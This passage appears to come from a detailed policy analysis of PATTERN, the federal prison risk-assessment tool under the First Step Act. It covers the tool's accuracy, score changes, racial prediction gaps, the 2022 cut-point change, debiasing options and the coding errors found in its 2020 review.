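The Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System*, published in July 2019, gave results from the developers' own tests of the first version of PATTERN and the older BRAVO-R on people released in 2014 and 2015. The Institute later reported figures for version 1.2. All the AUCs below use three years of follow-up.

| Tool | BRAVO-R | First PATTERN version | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3, fiscal 2019 releases |
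|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | .77 | .80 | .79 | .775 |
| General, women | .77 | .79 | .78 | .776 |
| Violent, men | .75 | .78 | .78 | .770 |
| Violent, women | .76 | .77 | .77 | .745 |

Accuracy has declined slightly. The table's columns differ in the people tested, the items and the weights, and the earlier versions relied on data with coding errors, so the table cannot be used to determine how much of the decline comes from the tool getting older. Version 1.3 had AUCs of .75 to .79 on groups of people released earlier.

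The reoffending rates by level have also stayed broadly similar. In 2019 the developers reported rates of 10, 30, 50 and 73 percent for men at minimum, low, medium and high risk. The medium and high rates are now higher, but the current levels have different cut points, so a man at medium risk in one report might be at low risk in the other.

The developers claimed that PATTERN improved on BRAVO-R, the tool the Bureau already had, by only .01 to .03. PATTERN's results on the 2019 releases are now close to BRAVO-R's results on the older ones. BRAVO-R might have become less accurate too, but the 2024 review did not test it on the same people, so these reports don't show whether PATTERN still predicts better.

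In 2019 the Department also advertised PATTERN as 15 percent more predictive than other American risk tools, whose AUCs averaged .684. That claim is weaker than the BRAVO-R comparison because the AUC depends on the people being scored as well as the tool. A mixture of very risky and very safe people is easier to rank than a group of similar people. A fair comparison would score the same people with every tool.

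### Whether a change in the score means anything

Under the Act, prisoners are supposed to be able to lower their risk, so the reviews also test whether scores change and whether those changes predict recidivism. 29,954 of the men and 4,139 of the women had the two assessments this test requires.

Most people stayed at the same level. On the general tool, 30.5 percent of the men dropped at least one level between their first and last assessments, 66.5 percent stayed where they were and 3 percent rose. The average score fell by 7.5 points. When the researchers combined the general and violent results, the share of men in the lower risk group rose from 40.4 to 49.9 percent, and the share of women from 75.2 to 82 percent. (One sentence in the review describes this shift backwards, but its chart has the right figures.)

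People whose level fell reoffended less. Within three years, 35.5 percent of the men who had dropped a level on the general tool had reoffended, compared with 47.4 percent of those who had stayed at the same level and 64.8 percent of those who had risen. Because no one can drop from minimum risk or rise from high risk, the three groups had different mixes of starting levels, which makes this comparison rough.

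The researchers dealt with this by comparing men who had the same first score. Among them, each extra point gained in prison went with 6 percent higher odds of general recidivism (the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). Suppose two men start with the same score. One man's score never changes, and he has a 50 percent chance of reoffending. The other man's score falls by 7.5 points, the average drop. His odds are lower by a factor of 1.06 to the power of 7.5, or about 1.55, so his chance of reoffending is about 39 percent.

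A point on the first score raised the odds by 5 percent, almost the same as a point of change. If the two effects were equal, the first score would add nothing once the last score was known, and a man whose score had fallen to 34 would have the same predicted risk as one who arrived with 34 and stayed there. This is nearly true of the general tools, which supports the Bureau's practice of replacing earlier scores with the latest one. It is less true of the violent tool for women, where a point on the first score raised the three-year odds by 18 percent and a point of change raised them by only 12 percent.

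Ageing, as scored by the age item, accounted for 2.4 of the 7.5 points by which men's general scores fell, or 32 percent. It accounted for 46.7 percent of the fall in men's violent scores, but only 16.9 percent of the fall in women's general scores and 7.1 percent of the fall in their violent scores.

These figures understate how much the passing of time alone contributes to the fall, because they count only the age item. Past violence and escapes also lose points as they get older. On the general tool for men, for example, a minor escape counts for 9 points in the first five years, 6 in the next five, and 3 after that. The review does not break down the rest of the fall, so it gives no figure for how much came from courses or treatment.

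### Why falling scores do not show that programmes work

A lower score after a course could mean that the course changed the person, or that people who were already determined to stay out of prison signed up for courses. The researchers' findings fit both explanations equally well.

The tool's design makes this hard to untangle. Completing programmes lowers a person's score because, in the data used to build the tool, people who had completed them reoffended less. Finding the same link in a later year confirms that it is stable but adds no evidence about its cause. Time served is a further complication, because a man with eight years between assessments has had more chances to complete programmes than a man with one, and has also aged more.

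To measure a course's effect, researchers would need to compare people who took it with similar people who wanted it but did not get it. They could do this if places were assigned by lottery. The Bureau's long waiting lists might also allow such a comparison, but GAO found the waiting-list data inaccurate. By September 2025 the Bureau had completed evaluations of only two of its 48 recidivism reduction programmes, one of which was anger management. Among people who went back to prison, those who had completed the anger management programme stayed out for about a year and eight months, three months longer than those who had not. The evaluators did not state whether the difference was statistically significant.

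### Tests on people who never had a score

The reviews show that PATTERN would have predicted well, but the main limit of all these results is that they come from people who did not know it existed. Everyone in the published tests had left prison by the end of September 2019, and the Bureau began scoring prisoners in January 2020.

Prisoners now have reasons to behave differently from those released in the past. About 55 percent of the 2019 group had completed at least one of the programmes that PATTERN counts, with no prospect of a lower score, so completion may have been a good sign of motivation. Once a course can move someone from medium to low risk, less motivated people will take it too, and the same 3 points may then predict less. They may instead predict more if the courses work and the incentive brings in people who would otherwise have missed them. Tests on earlier releases cannot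 show which effect is larger.

Staff decisions may also have changed. A guard who writes up a minor offence today can affect a prisoner's release date through the score, which was not the case when staff wrote the incident reports in the 2019 data.

### The gap in publication

The Federal Bureau of Prisons' web page *AG Reports on FSA* lists four reviews of PATTERN, published in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. The third had been due in late 2022. No review came out in 2025.

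The page lists no later review of PATTERN. In January 2026 GAO concluded that the Institute had validated the tool "on an annual basis", as the Act requires. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 17 months that had passed by then without a new review.

Enough follow-up time has passed for a newer review. The Institute announced that its next review would cover people released in fiscal 2020, whose three-year follow-up ended in September 2023. By January 2026, three years had also passed for everyone released in fiscal 2021 and 2022. Collecting and checking arrest records takes time, but the delay leaves the public with no accuracy figures for anyone who had a PATTERN score in prison.

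### Why later releases are harder to read

Even with the data, a test on later releases would involve more than repeating the earlier tests. The Institute warned in 2024 that the fiscal 2020 group might have earned extra credits because of their scores, and that the pandemic might have affected both releases and arrests.

Early releases on time credits began only in January 2022, so credits should have had little effect on who left prison in fiscal 2020 and 2021. Those two years could give a fairly clean test of the score if researchers can account for the pandemic. Since 2022, the score itself has affected who leaves prison and when.

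When the Bureau first applied credits, people at minimum and low risk could leave months early, so a single year's releases might include unusually many of them. The overall reoffending rate would then fall even if nobody behaved differently. Early release might also affect what people do afterwards. If low-risk people reoffend less after leaving early, the tool may have identified them correctly, or the extra months at home with a job may have helped them. A simple comparison of scores and arrests cannot separate these two explanations.

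The tests measure reoffending by counting arrests, so the pandemic affects their results, because police activity changed in 2020. The Institute also mentions the civil unrest of that summer. If arrests fell by the same proportion for everyone, measured reoffending rates would drop at every risk level and PATTERN would seem to overstate risk, but the AUC would barely change. If police mainly stopped making arrests for minor offences, the AUC could change too.

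The fiscal 2019 results have this problem too, because everyone in that group was out of prison and under observation throughout 2020. Their general recidivism rate was 44.8 percent, slightly below the 46.2 percent that the Council on Criminal Justice (2023), a think tank, reports for people released in 2018. The pandemic may account for some of that difference.

Because of these difficulties, researchers could report results in future tests separately for people who left early on credits and people who served their full terms. They could also compare released people's arrest rates with those of other people in the same places and months.

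### An estimate for people released under the Act

*First Step Act* (Bhati, 2024), a nongovernmental study for the Council on Criminal Justice, is the nearest thing to evidence on later releases. It compares people released under the Act with similar people released before it. The Bureau had reported that 9.7 percent of the 44,673 people released under the Act between 2020 and January 2024 had been rearrested or returned to prison.

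That figure can't be fairly compared with the 44.8 percent for all releases in 2019, because the people released under the Act were lower risk on average and many had been out for only a short time. Among low-risk men released in fiscal 2019, for example, 15.9 percent had reoffended after one year and 31.4 percent after three. Bhati therefore estimated that 21.5 percent of the people released in 2019 would have reoffended if they had had the same mix of risk levels and the same time in the community as those released under the Act. The rate for people released under the Act was about 55 percent lower than this estimate, and it was lower at each of the four risk levels.

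Bhati had no individual records, so the estimate relies on published totals and on assumptions about how the groups were made up. It also treats people at the same risk level as alike, which is doubtful because the Act excludes people with disqualifying offences and wardens screen the petitions of people at medium and high risk. If wardens choose at all well, the people they approve will do better than others at the same level, even if the Act has no effect on anyone's behaviour. The count also begins in 2020, two years before the first releases on time credits, so it must include people who left under other parts of the Act.

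Bhati counted arrests from 2020 to 2022 for the earlier releases, while people released under the Act entered the count at various times from 2020 to 2023. Because the periods differ, pandemic disruption could have lowered one group's arrests more than the other's.

The estimate has also changed considerably, which is another reason for caution. In August 2023 the Council estimated that recidivism was 37 percent lower among people released under the Act, at 12.4 percent compared with an estimated 19.8 percent for the comparison group, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *New CCJ Analysis Estimates First Step Act Releases Have Lower Recidivism Rates*. Sixteen months later, the comparison rate was higher and the actual rate was lower. The second analysis included more people and used 2019 rather than 2018 releases as its baseline, so the change does not necessarily mean that the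 Act had become more effective.

Bhati also used the rates to estimate that people released under the Act may have accounted for between 3,938 and 4,837 fewer arrests than the comparison group would have. The Council's headline uses the larger number. The rates also include technical violations, such as breaking a rule of supervision, which are not new crimes. These violations made up about 31 percent of the recorded recidivism among people released under the Act through 2022.

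Bhati does not attribute the whole difference to the Act. Only about 54 percent of the people released under it had completed a recidivism reduction programme, and the pandemic had slowed the programmes, so the programmes alone are unlikely to have caused a 55 percent reduction. A proper evaluation would need records showing how each person was released, which programmes they completed, how much time their credits saved and what any new arrest was for.

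## Tests for racial and ethnic bias

In its 2024 review, the National Institute of Justice published the counts needed for the Act's fairness comparison. The table, calculated from those counts, shows the share of men released in fiscal 2019 who reoffended within three years, by risk level on the general tool.

| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
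| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |

Black men reoffended less often than white men at every risk level, and the difference was largest at medium risk, at 8 percentage points. Relative to white men, the tool overestimated the risk of Black men and underestimated that of Native American men. Native American men rated low risk reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium risk, but under the Act's rules only the Black men would have needed a warden's permission to use time credits.

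Because the levels are so wide, the Institute's consultants rely mainly on a regression test, which compares people with the same score.

### How the regression test works

Logistic regression estimates how much each fact about a person raises or lowers the odds of an outcome. For each of the four tools, the consultants fit four models, which predict reoffending from:

1. race and ethnicity alone, to see how much the groups differ overall
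2. the PATTERN score alone, to see whether it predicts reoffending
3. the score together with race and ethnicity, to see whether groups with the same score reoffend at different rates
4. the same facts plus a term for each combination of group and score, to see whether the difference changes as scores rise

Model 3 tests for differential prediction, with white people as the baseline. A negative result for another group means that its members reoffended less often than white people with the same score. The tool therefore overstated their risk relative to white people's, or equivalently, understated white people's risk relative to theirs. The test measures only the difference between the two groups.

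For fiscal 2019, the model's odds ratio for Black men on the general tool was 0.71, so their odds of reoffending were 29 percent lower than those of white men with the same score. If white men with a certain score had a 50 percent chance of reoffending (odds of 1), Black men with that score would have about a 42 percent chance (odds of 0.71). If the white men's chance were 10 percent, the Black men's would be about 7 percent.

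The consultants summarize these varying gaps in one figure, the average marginal effect. The model predicts each man's chance of reoffending twice, once as if he were white and once as if he were Black, with his score unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions was 6.6 percentage points in fiscal 2019.

That average understates the gap near the boundary between low and medium risk, where the gap has the most effect on time credits. In December 2021, the National Institute of Justice published results for women released in 2014 and 2015. At the boundary then in use, about 54 percent of white women reoffended, compared with about 44 percent of Black and Hispanic women. The average gap was only about 6 points for both groups.

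### Results for fiscal 2019

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each group and white people with the same score. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Tool | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | -6.6 | -4.3 | +12.5 | -9.3 |
| General, women | -7.9 | -4.4 | +11.1 | -9.9 (n.s.) |
| Violent, men | +4.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 (n.s.) | -2.1 (n.s.) |
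| Violent, women | +1.6 | +0.9 (n.s.) | +2.2 (n.s.) | -3.3 (n.s.) |

The result for Black women is visible even without a regression. Their average general score was almost the same as white women's (20.5 and 20.3), and the tool put slightly more of them in the higher risk group (21 and 20 percent). Yet 26.6 percent of the Black women reoffended, compared with 34.2 percent of the white women. (The text of the 2024 review gives much lower shares for the higher risk group, but those figures come from the violent tool.)

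The violent tool instead underestimates risk for Black men, who had more violent rearrests than white men with the same score. This does not offset the general tool's overestimate, because a general score that is too high can put a Black man in the higher risk group even if his violent score is too low.

The large gap for Native Americans may come partly from missing records. The National Institute of Justice noted in 2021 that tribal reservations reportedly did not have to report arrests to the national police network until recently. Missing arrests would make a person's criminal history look shorter and their score too low. Federal courts also handle serious crimes on reservations that state courts would handle elsewhere, so Native Americans in federal prison may differ from other federal prisoners in ways the score does not capture.

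The Institute also reports the AUC for each group. On the general tool it was .799 for white men, .753 for Black men and .734 for Native American men. The AUC measures how well the tool ranks people within a group, not whether it treats one group more harshly than another. If the Bureau added 20 points to every Black man's score, the AUC for Black men would stay the same. In *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, Gerchick and Buskey (2022) called the group AUCs an incomplete and potentially misleading picture of racial disparities. They also objected that the Department tests the general and violent tools separately, although prisoners receive one combined risk level. The 2024 review still gives error rates by race only for the separate tools.

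### How the gap for Black men grew

At one time, Black men and white men with the same general score reoffended at nearly the same rate. The table shows the racial gap in reoffending at equal scores next to each group's overall reoffending rate, calculated from the counts in the 2021 and 2024 reviews.

| Year of release | White men who reoffended | Black men who reoffended | Gap at equal scores |
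|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 and 2015 | 40.2% | 55.4% | -0.5 (n.s.) |
| 2016 | 40.9% | 52.8% | -2.1 |
| 2017 | 43.1% | 54.5% | -3.0 |
| 2019 | 43.2% | 50.0% | -6.6 |

Over these years, Black men's reoffending rate fell and white men's rose, so the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 7. The gap in scores did not shrink as quickly, and in fiscal 2019 Black men still averaged 42.8 points on the general tool, compared with 29.8 for white men. A tool with fixed weights can't adjust when one group's behaviour changes or when police start treating that group differently.

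The revision that produced version 1.3 did not cause the gap. When the consultants ran the same test on the original version 1.2 data for 2014 and 2015, they found a statistically significant gap of 1 point for Black men.

The pandemic may have contributed to the 2019 result if arrests fell more among Black men than among white men, but it probably does not explain the whole result. The consultants found similar gaps when they followed people for only one year, which ended before the pandemic for anyone released before March 2019.

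A change over time explains even less of the gap for Black women. That gap was present in the data the developers used to build the tool, and it was already 5.8 points for releases in 2014 and 2015. It was 6.9 points for 2018 releases and 7.9 for 2019. The gap for Hispanic men instead narrowed in the latest test, from about 6 points to 4.3.

### Error rates and what base rates can explain

The error rates on the general tool differ more between Black and white men than the regression results do.

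| General tool, fiscal 2019 | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | .43 | .50 |
| In the higher risk group | .38 | .59 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | .72 | .66 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | .37 | .23 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | .19 | .41 |

Among men who did not reoffend, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have had a higher risk rating. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used a mathematical identity to show why differing base rates of reoffending make some of this gap unavoidable.

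Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffended. The tool correctly put N × p × (1 − FNR) of them in the higher risk group. These people make up a share PPV of everyone in that group, so for each of them the group contains (1 − PPV)/PPV people who did not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number who did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

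FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Institute's counts necessarily fit the identity. The product is 1.00 × 0.524 × 0.775 = .41 for Black men and 0.760 × 0.396 × 0.630 = .19 for white men.

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in Florida, centred on this conflict.

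The identity also shows how much of the gap the base rates alone would force. If Black men had the same PPV and FNR as white men but kept their own base rate of 50 percent, their false positive rate would be 1.00 × 0.396 × 0.630, or .25. Base rates therefore account for 6 of the 22 points between .19 and .41. Giving Black men their actual, lower PPV raises the figure to .33, and their lower FNR brings it to .41. (Making these changes in a different order would divide the gap somewhat differently.)

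This calculation does not prove that the other 16 points are bias. The lower FNR means that the tool flagged a larger share of the Black men who reoffended, which happens when a group's scores are higher and everyone has the same cut point. Those higher scores partly reflect the higher base rate. The lower PPV is harder to explain by the base rate, because a higher base rate would normally raise the PPV. The lower PPV is consistent with the regression result that the tool overstates Black men's risk.

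A higher false positive rate for one group is weak evidence of bias on its own, as the violent tool shows. Its false positive rate was .47 for Black men and .29 for white men, but 24.8 percent of Black men had a violent rearrest, compared with 13 percent of white men. If the tool's positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black men had matched those for white men, its false positive rate for Black men would have been .64. At equal scores, the tool understated Black men's risk, even though their false positive rate was higher.

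### Whether arrests measure offending

All these tests count an arrest as reoffending. Gerchick and Buskey argue that arrests measure what police do more reliably than they measure crime. They cite studies that found racial discrimination in traffic stops, searches and arrests, and note that many arrests never lead to a conviction. They also object to counting returns to prison for breaking supervision rules, because officers watch people on supervised release closely and can send them back for minor violations.

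If this is right, the regression understates the general tool's bias. Suppose police rearrest 50 of every 100 white men with a certain score and 43 of every 100 Black men with the same score. If 5 of those 43 arrests happened only because police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the real gap is 12 points rather than 7. The same correction could shrink or remove the 4.9-point gap on the violent tool, where Black men appear riskier than their scores suggest. Gerchick and Buskey cite research that casts doubt on arrests as a measure of violent crime too, though arrests for violent offences are often thought to depend less on police discretion.

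The regression test cannot detect bias in the arrest records, because it uses those records as its measure of reoffending. If unequal policing inflated both Black men's criminal histories and their later arrests by the right amounts, PATTERN could pass the test and still overstate their risk of committing a crime.

The Institute accepts that the data may be biased but argues that some group differences could remain even after every bias was corrected. In fiscal 2019, 29 percent of the white men were over 50, compared with 12 percent of the Black men. A third of the white men were in the lowest category for criminal history, compared with an eighth of the Black men. If age and past convictions really predict reoffending, an accurate tool will give the two groups different scores. The Institute adds that it is often difficult or impossible to tell genuine differences from those that systemic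 bias created.

This is a reasonable defence of differential impact, the uneven spread of groups across the risk levels. It is stronger for age than for criminal history, which depends on earlier decisions by police and prosecutors. It does not justify differential prediction, since people with the same score should reoffend at about the same rate regardless of group. The National Institute of Justice calls differential prediction a form of racial bias and its main concern about PATTERN.

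It is less clear how large a gap is acceptable. The consultants use a method from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, guidelines from three American professional associations. The guidelines call for follow-up studies when groups differ but do not require abandoning the test. The Act goes further, calling for the Department to reduce disparities as far as possible. With tens of thousands of people in a sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant, but the gaps on the general tool are not small.

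### Dropping items from the score

The Department's first remedy, in January 2020, was to remove the items for age at first arrest and voluntary surrender. Both could carry earlier disparities into the score. A person arrested young because of where he lived would get extra points, and only people whom a court had allowed to report to prison on their own could benefit from the surrender item.

Removing the items, which remain out of the tool, reduced accuracy only slightly. The AUC of the general tool for men fell from .80 to .79, and some of that drop may have come from other changes the Department made at the same time. Those changes also make the benefit harder to measure. Tests on version 1.2 still showed overprediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian men, so removing the items did not solve the problem.

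Deleting more items would involve a difficult trade-off, because criminal history differs sharply between groups but is also one of the strongest predictors in the score. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor at the University of Surrey, said in NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released* that a tool using criminal history, prison discipline and education is almost certain to have disparities unless its designers correct for biases in the institutions that produce those records.

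### Moving the cut points in 2022

GPB's *Flaws plague tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* reported in January 2022 that the Justice Department was considering new cut points and might not be able to remove all the racial bias. The Attorney General approved the new cut points that April. On the general tool for men, the highest score that counted as low risk rose from 32 to 39 points.

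The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) estimated the effect from data on people released in fiscal 2016 and 2017. The table gives the share of men whom the general tool placed in the lower risk group.

| | All men | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cut points | 44.0% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 21.7% | 70.0% |
| New cut points | 55.2% | 65.2% | 43.1% | 64.4% | 33.8% | 78.9% |
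| Relative increase | 26% | 17% | 36% | 26% | 56% | 13% |

News coverage emphasised the 36 percent increase for Black men. That figure is large partly because so few Black men were in the lower risk group before. The share of Black men in that group rose by about 11 percentage points and the share of white men by about 10, so the gap between them narrowed only from 24 points to 22. Women gained less, about 5 points overall, because most were already in the lower risk group.

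The change also raised the reoffending rate in the lower risk group. Under the new cut points, 28.1 percent of the men in the group had reoffended. Under the old ones, the rate was about 23 percent, based on the Institute's counts for the same releases. Together, these figures imply that roughly 49 percent of the men who moved into the group had reoffended. The rest had not, and under the old cut points they would have needed a warden's permission to use their credits.

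The Department kept the violent tool's cut points to protect public safety, so the change to the general tool does not help a man whose violent score puts him at medium or high risk. This limits the benefit for Black men, 56 percent of whom were in the higher risk group on the violent tool in fiscal 2019, compared with 35 percent of white men.

False positive rates were lower after the cut points changed. Under the old cut points, the general tool's rate was .50 for Black men and .24 for white men released in 2017. Under the new ones, the rates for men released in 2019 were .41 and .19. False negative rates rose by about 9 points in both groups. Because the 2017 and 2019 figures cover different people, the cut points may not account for the whole difference.

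Moving a cut point can't reduce differential prediction as the regression measures it, because everyone keeps the same score. The 2022 change let more people in every group use their credits, but a Black man and a white man with 41 points still had different chances of reoffending. The new cut points were still in use when the Institute published its 2024 review.

Gerchick and Buskey proposed a bigger change, which would count a prisoner as lower risk if the violent tool rated him minimum or low and the general tool did not rate him high. This would help men whose general score is in the medium range, where the general tool overstates Black men's risk. But it would give more weight to the violent tool, whose ratings differ just as much between Black and white men. They wanted the Department to start measuring violent recidivism by convictions before making this change.

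### Using reconviction instead of rearrest

Advocates had been asking for a conviction-based measure of recidivism since 2019. The Department of Justice refused in 2020, saying that it lacked the data and that other federal agencies also counted arrests, which made comparisons easier. In April 2022 the Department agreed to review its definition of recidivism. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the Data Science Discovery Program at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how to record reconvictions among people released from federal prison.

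Measuring recidivism by reconviction instead of arrest would require researchers to fit the model again, choose new cut points and repeat the tests for each group. If they only counted convictions in the next validation and kept the weights designed to predict arrests, the score might match reconviction rates even less well.

Using reconviction as the measure would exclude arrests that courts found baseless or prosecutors dropped. It would also miss crimes that prosecutors could not prove, and it would add any bias in charging and plea bargaining. Cases take time to reach a verdict, so researchers might have to wait longer for results. Fewer people would count as reoffending, which would make estimates for small groups less certain, especially on the women's violent-recidivism tool.

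The Institute expects reconviction data to reduce the disparities only partly, if at all. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data.

The Department could make a smaller change sooner. Gerchick and Buskey argue that it could stop counting technical violations as recidivism without waiting for conviction records, because it should already know why people return to federal custody. They asked the Department to test this change and publish the results. The Institute's August 2024 review still counted any return to custody as general recidivism.

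### Statistical debiasing

Statistical debiasing changes the model so that its errors fall more evenly across groups. In 2021, the Institute's consultants described one attempt. They looked for items that predicted reoffending differently for different groups, adjusted the points for the item with the largest difference, and refitted the model to find the next.

This reduced bias in some comparisons but not across all five groups. The score sheet gives everyone the same points for the same answer, so a change meant to correct one group's scores also affects the others. For example, the violent tool for men underpredicted Black men's risk. The researchers could correct this by raising the points for items common among Black men, but that would also raise the scores of Hispanic men with the same records, whose risk the tool was then predicting about as well as white men's. On the general tool,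 a change that lowered Black men's scores could also lower Native American men's, which are already too low.

Other methods of reducing bias might work better, but the consultants warned that some would make the tool less accurate and that many need race as an input. They also cited researchers who had reduced bias in other risk tools but still advised caution about using such methods in practice.

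In April 2022 the National Institute of Justice said its consultants were pursuing state-of-the-art methods to reduce or eliminate differential prediction. Greg Ridgeway of the University of Pennsylvania joined them as a statistical consultant in 2023. The 2024 review did not report a debiased version of PATTERN, and in January 2026 Department officials told GAO they had not identified an ideal solution.

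### Separate adjustments for each group

The most direct remedy would be to adjust the score by race. In 2021, the National Institute of Justice calculated the adjustments that would make other groups' general scores equivalent to white women's, among women released in 2014 and 2015. Scores would have to fall by 6.1 points for Black women, 4.4 for Hispanic women and 10.4 for Asian women, and rise by 15.9 for Native American women.

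The method divides a group's term in the regression by the effect of one point of score. The published figures appear to come from model 4, where the group term describes the gap at a score of zero, so some of them are unreliable as a single adjustment for everyone. For Asian men, the Institute published a reduction of 13.5 points, but the results of model 3 imply a reduction of only about 7.

The model 3 results for fiscal 2019 imply subtracting about 6 or 7 points for Black men and adding about 12 to 14 for Native American men. The 29-year-old man in the worked score has 41 points on the general tool. He would stay at medium risk if he were white, but if he were Black, the adjustment would bring him to 34 or 35, which is low risk. When he turns 30, his unadjusted score falls to 34. He would then be at low risk if he were white, but if he were Native American, the adjustment would bring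 him to 46 to 48, and he would still need the warden's permission to use his credits.

Adjusting the score for race would make the same score mean nearly the same chance of reoffending in every group, but it would also make a person's race directly affect when he could leave prison. Under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, American courts are very strict about government rules that classify people by race. The Department would have to show that the adjustment served a compelling purpose and that no less direct method would do.

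Supporters of a race-based adjustment could point to the Act's instruction to reduce disparities as far as possible, the failure of race-neutral methods so far, and PATTERN's existing use of separate tools for men and women. But courts generally allow the government more room to classify people by sex than by race, and a statute can't authorise what the Constitution forbids. The Department could avoid the harshest result, raising Native Americans' scores, by only subtracting points. The tool would then continue to understate their risk, though, and the adjustment would be harder to defend as a correction for accuracy.

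Separate tools for each group could be more accurate than a fixed adjustment because each item could have a different weight in each group. They would raise the same legal problem and would need enough data to set every weight. The fiscal 2019 releases included only 248 Native American women and 96 Asian women, one of whom had a violent rearrest. The Department said in 2022 that it would consider all legally permissible options, but version 1.3 still uses the same points and cut points for everyone of the same sex.

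## Errors found by re-examining the code, data and hand scoring

Tests for accuracy and bias compare scores with later arrests, on the assumption that each item in the data matches its label. In autumn 2020 Hester and Labrecque checked this assumption for PATTERN and found that it was often false. The National Institute of Justice had hired them in August to do the yearly review, and they had not helped to design the tool. They received the developers' data, the program files that prepared the data and fitted the models, and the supporting documents.

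The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published on 20 January 2021, lists the errors. Some were misprints in the published score sheet, and others were in the code, which measured many items differently from the way Bureau staff scored them. The Institute postponed the statistical revalidation until the tool was correct, so the first yearly review contained no new accuracy test.

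### Misprints in the score sheet

The developers had used the right values in their own analyses, but four values in the Department's reports were wrong. The Bureau's manual and score sheets had the same mistakes.

| Tool | Item | Printed | Correct | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, men | Time since last serious incident report | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Up to 3 points too many |
| General, women | Time since last serious incident report | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | Up to 3 points too few |
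| Violent, women | Criminal history | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Up to 10 points too many |
| General, men | Minimum risk | Below 11 | Below 9 | Scores of 9 and 10 rated minimum, not low |

The error in women's criminal history was the largest. A woman with 13 or more criminal history points got 20 points instead of 10 on the violent tool, where medium risk began at 20. The cut-point error for men mattered least, because minimum and low risk both belong to the lower risk group.

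The Bureau corrected the sheet, which became version 1.2-R, and reassessed the 1,745 people whose risk level had been wrong because of the misprints. Its deadline for doing so was 28 February 2021.

### Items that did not match their labels

The errors in the code took longer to correct because they had affected the weights.

| Item | Published description or Bureau practice | What the developers' code counted |
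|---|---|---|
| Age | Age at assessment | Age at release |
| Programmes completed | Courses a person finished | Courses a person took part in |
| Work programmes | A job in the prison industries counts once | Each day in the job counted as another programme |
| Drug treatment | Residential treatment earns the larger reduction | People who completed both kinds got credit only for the non-residential kind |
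| Incident reports | Reports from the last 120 months | Reports from the whole prison term |

Besides age, the code measured 11 items as of the day of release. But the Bureau has to score people at an assessment, which may take place months earlier. The difference matters most for drug treatment, which prisons tend to provide shortly before release. In the developers' data, 21 percent of people had completed treatment. In the corrected data, which stop at the last assessment, the figure was 7 percent, as the National Institute of Justice reported in December 2021. The Bureau had also changed some of its data sources, so the coding errors may not explain the whole drop.

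Bureau staff were mostly scoring these items as the published descriptions required, but the Bureau applied the weights to different measurements from those used to derive them. The Bureau also counted incident reports from before trial and during transfers, which the developers had left out.

A mistake in one item can change the weights of the others, because the model weighs all the items together. For example, if the code counts many people who dropped out of courses as having finished them, finishing a course looks like a weaker sign of success than it is, and the model may rely more on a related item such as education. When the consultants refitted the models with corrected items, 37 of the 60 weights (15 items in each of four tools) changed. In the final version 1.3, each step on the programme item takes 3 points off a man's general score instead of 2, and each step on the education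 item takes off 1 instead of 2.

### How many people changed risk level

The consultants used the new weights to build a provisional version 1.3, with cut points that kept about the same share of people at each level. They and the Bureau's research office then separately calculated risk levels under both versions for everyone in the prison population on 28 November 2020. They compared the versions only after confirming that their two sets of results matched.

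| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in custody | 122,891 | 7,778 | 130,669 |
| Different risk level | 13,410 (10.9%) | 760 (9.8%) | 14,170 (10.8%) |
| Moved from lower to higher risk group | 2,337 | 248 | 2,585 |
| Moved from higher to lower risk group | 2,793 | 100 | 2,893 |
| Changed risk group in either direction | 5,130 (4.2%) | 348 (4.5%) | 5,478 (4.2%) |

The faulty weights had put 2,893 people in the higher risk group who belonged in the lower one under the corrected weights, and 2,585 people in the lower group who belonged in the higher one. The remaining 8,692 changed level but stayed in the same risk group, so the rules for their credits did not change.

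Under the published score sheets, the change from version 1.2 to version 1.3 could move a man from low to medium risk. A 45-year-old man with a current violent offence, 8 criminal history points, a high school diploma, no drug problem, no incident reports and no completed courses would score 30 on the general tool in version 1.2, the highest low-risk score. He would score 35 in version 1.3, because the diploma and the absence of a drug problem take off fewer points. That would have made him medium risk under the cut points published in December 2021, but the Attorney General's change in April 2022 would have returned him to low risk. The 29-year-old in the earlier worked example has 41 points in both versions, because the changes to his items cancel out.

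The violent tool for women changed most, and 26.7 percent of women moved to a different level on it. Few of these changes affected a woman's overall level, because the general tool usually determines it.

### The press figure of 14,000

In January 2022, *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early*, an NPR report carried by WUNC, said that about 14,000 people were in the wrong risk categories. In an NPR broadcast carried by GPB, the correspondent added that these people still needed re-evaluation. The number matches the 14,170 people in the table, so it describes the same finding as the 10.9 and 9.8 percent figures.

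The January 2021 review originally promised that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. The National Institute of Justice later changed this to only the 1,745 people affected by misprints, explaining that the Attorney General had not approved the provisional version.

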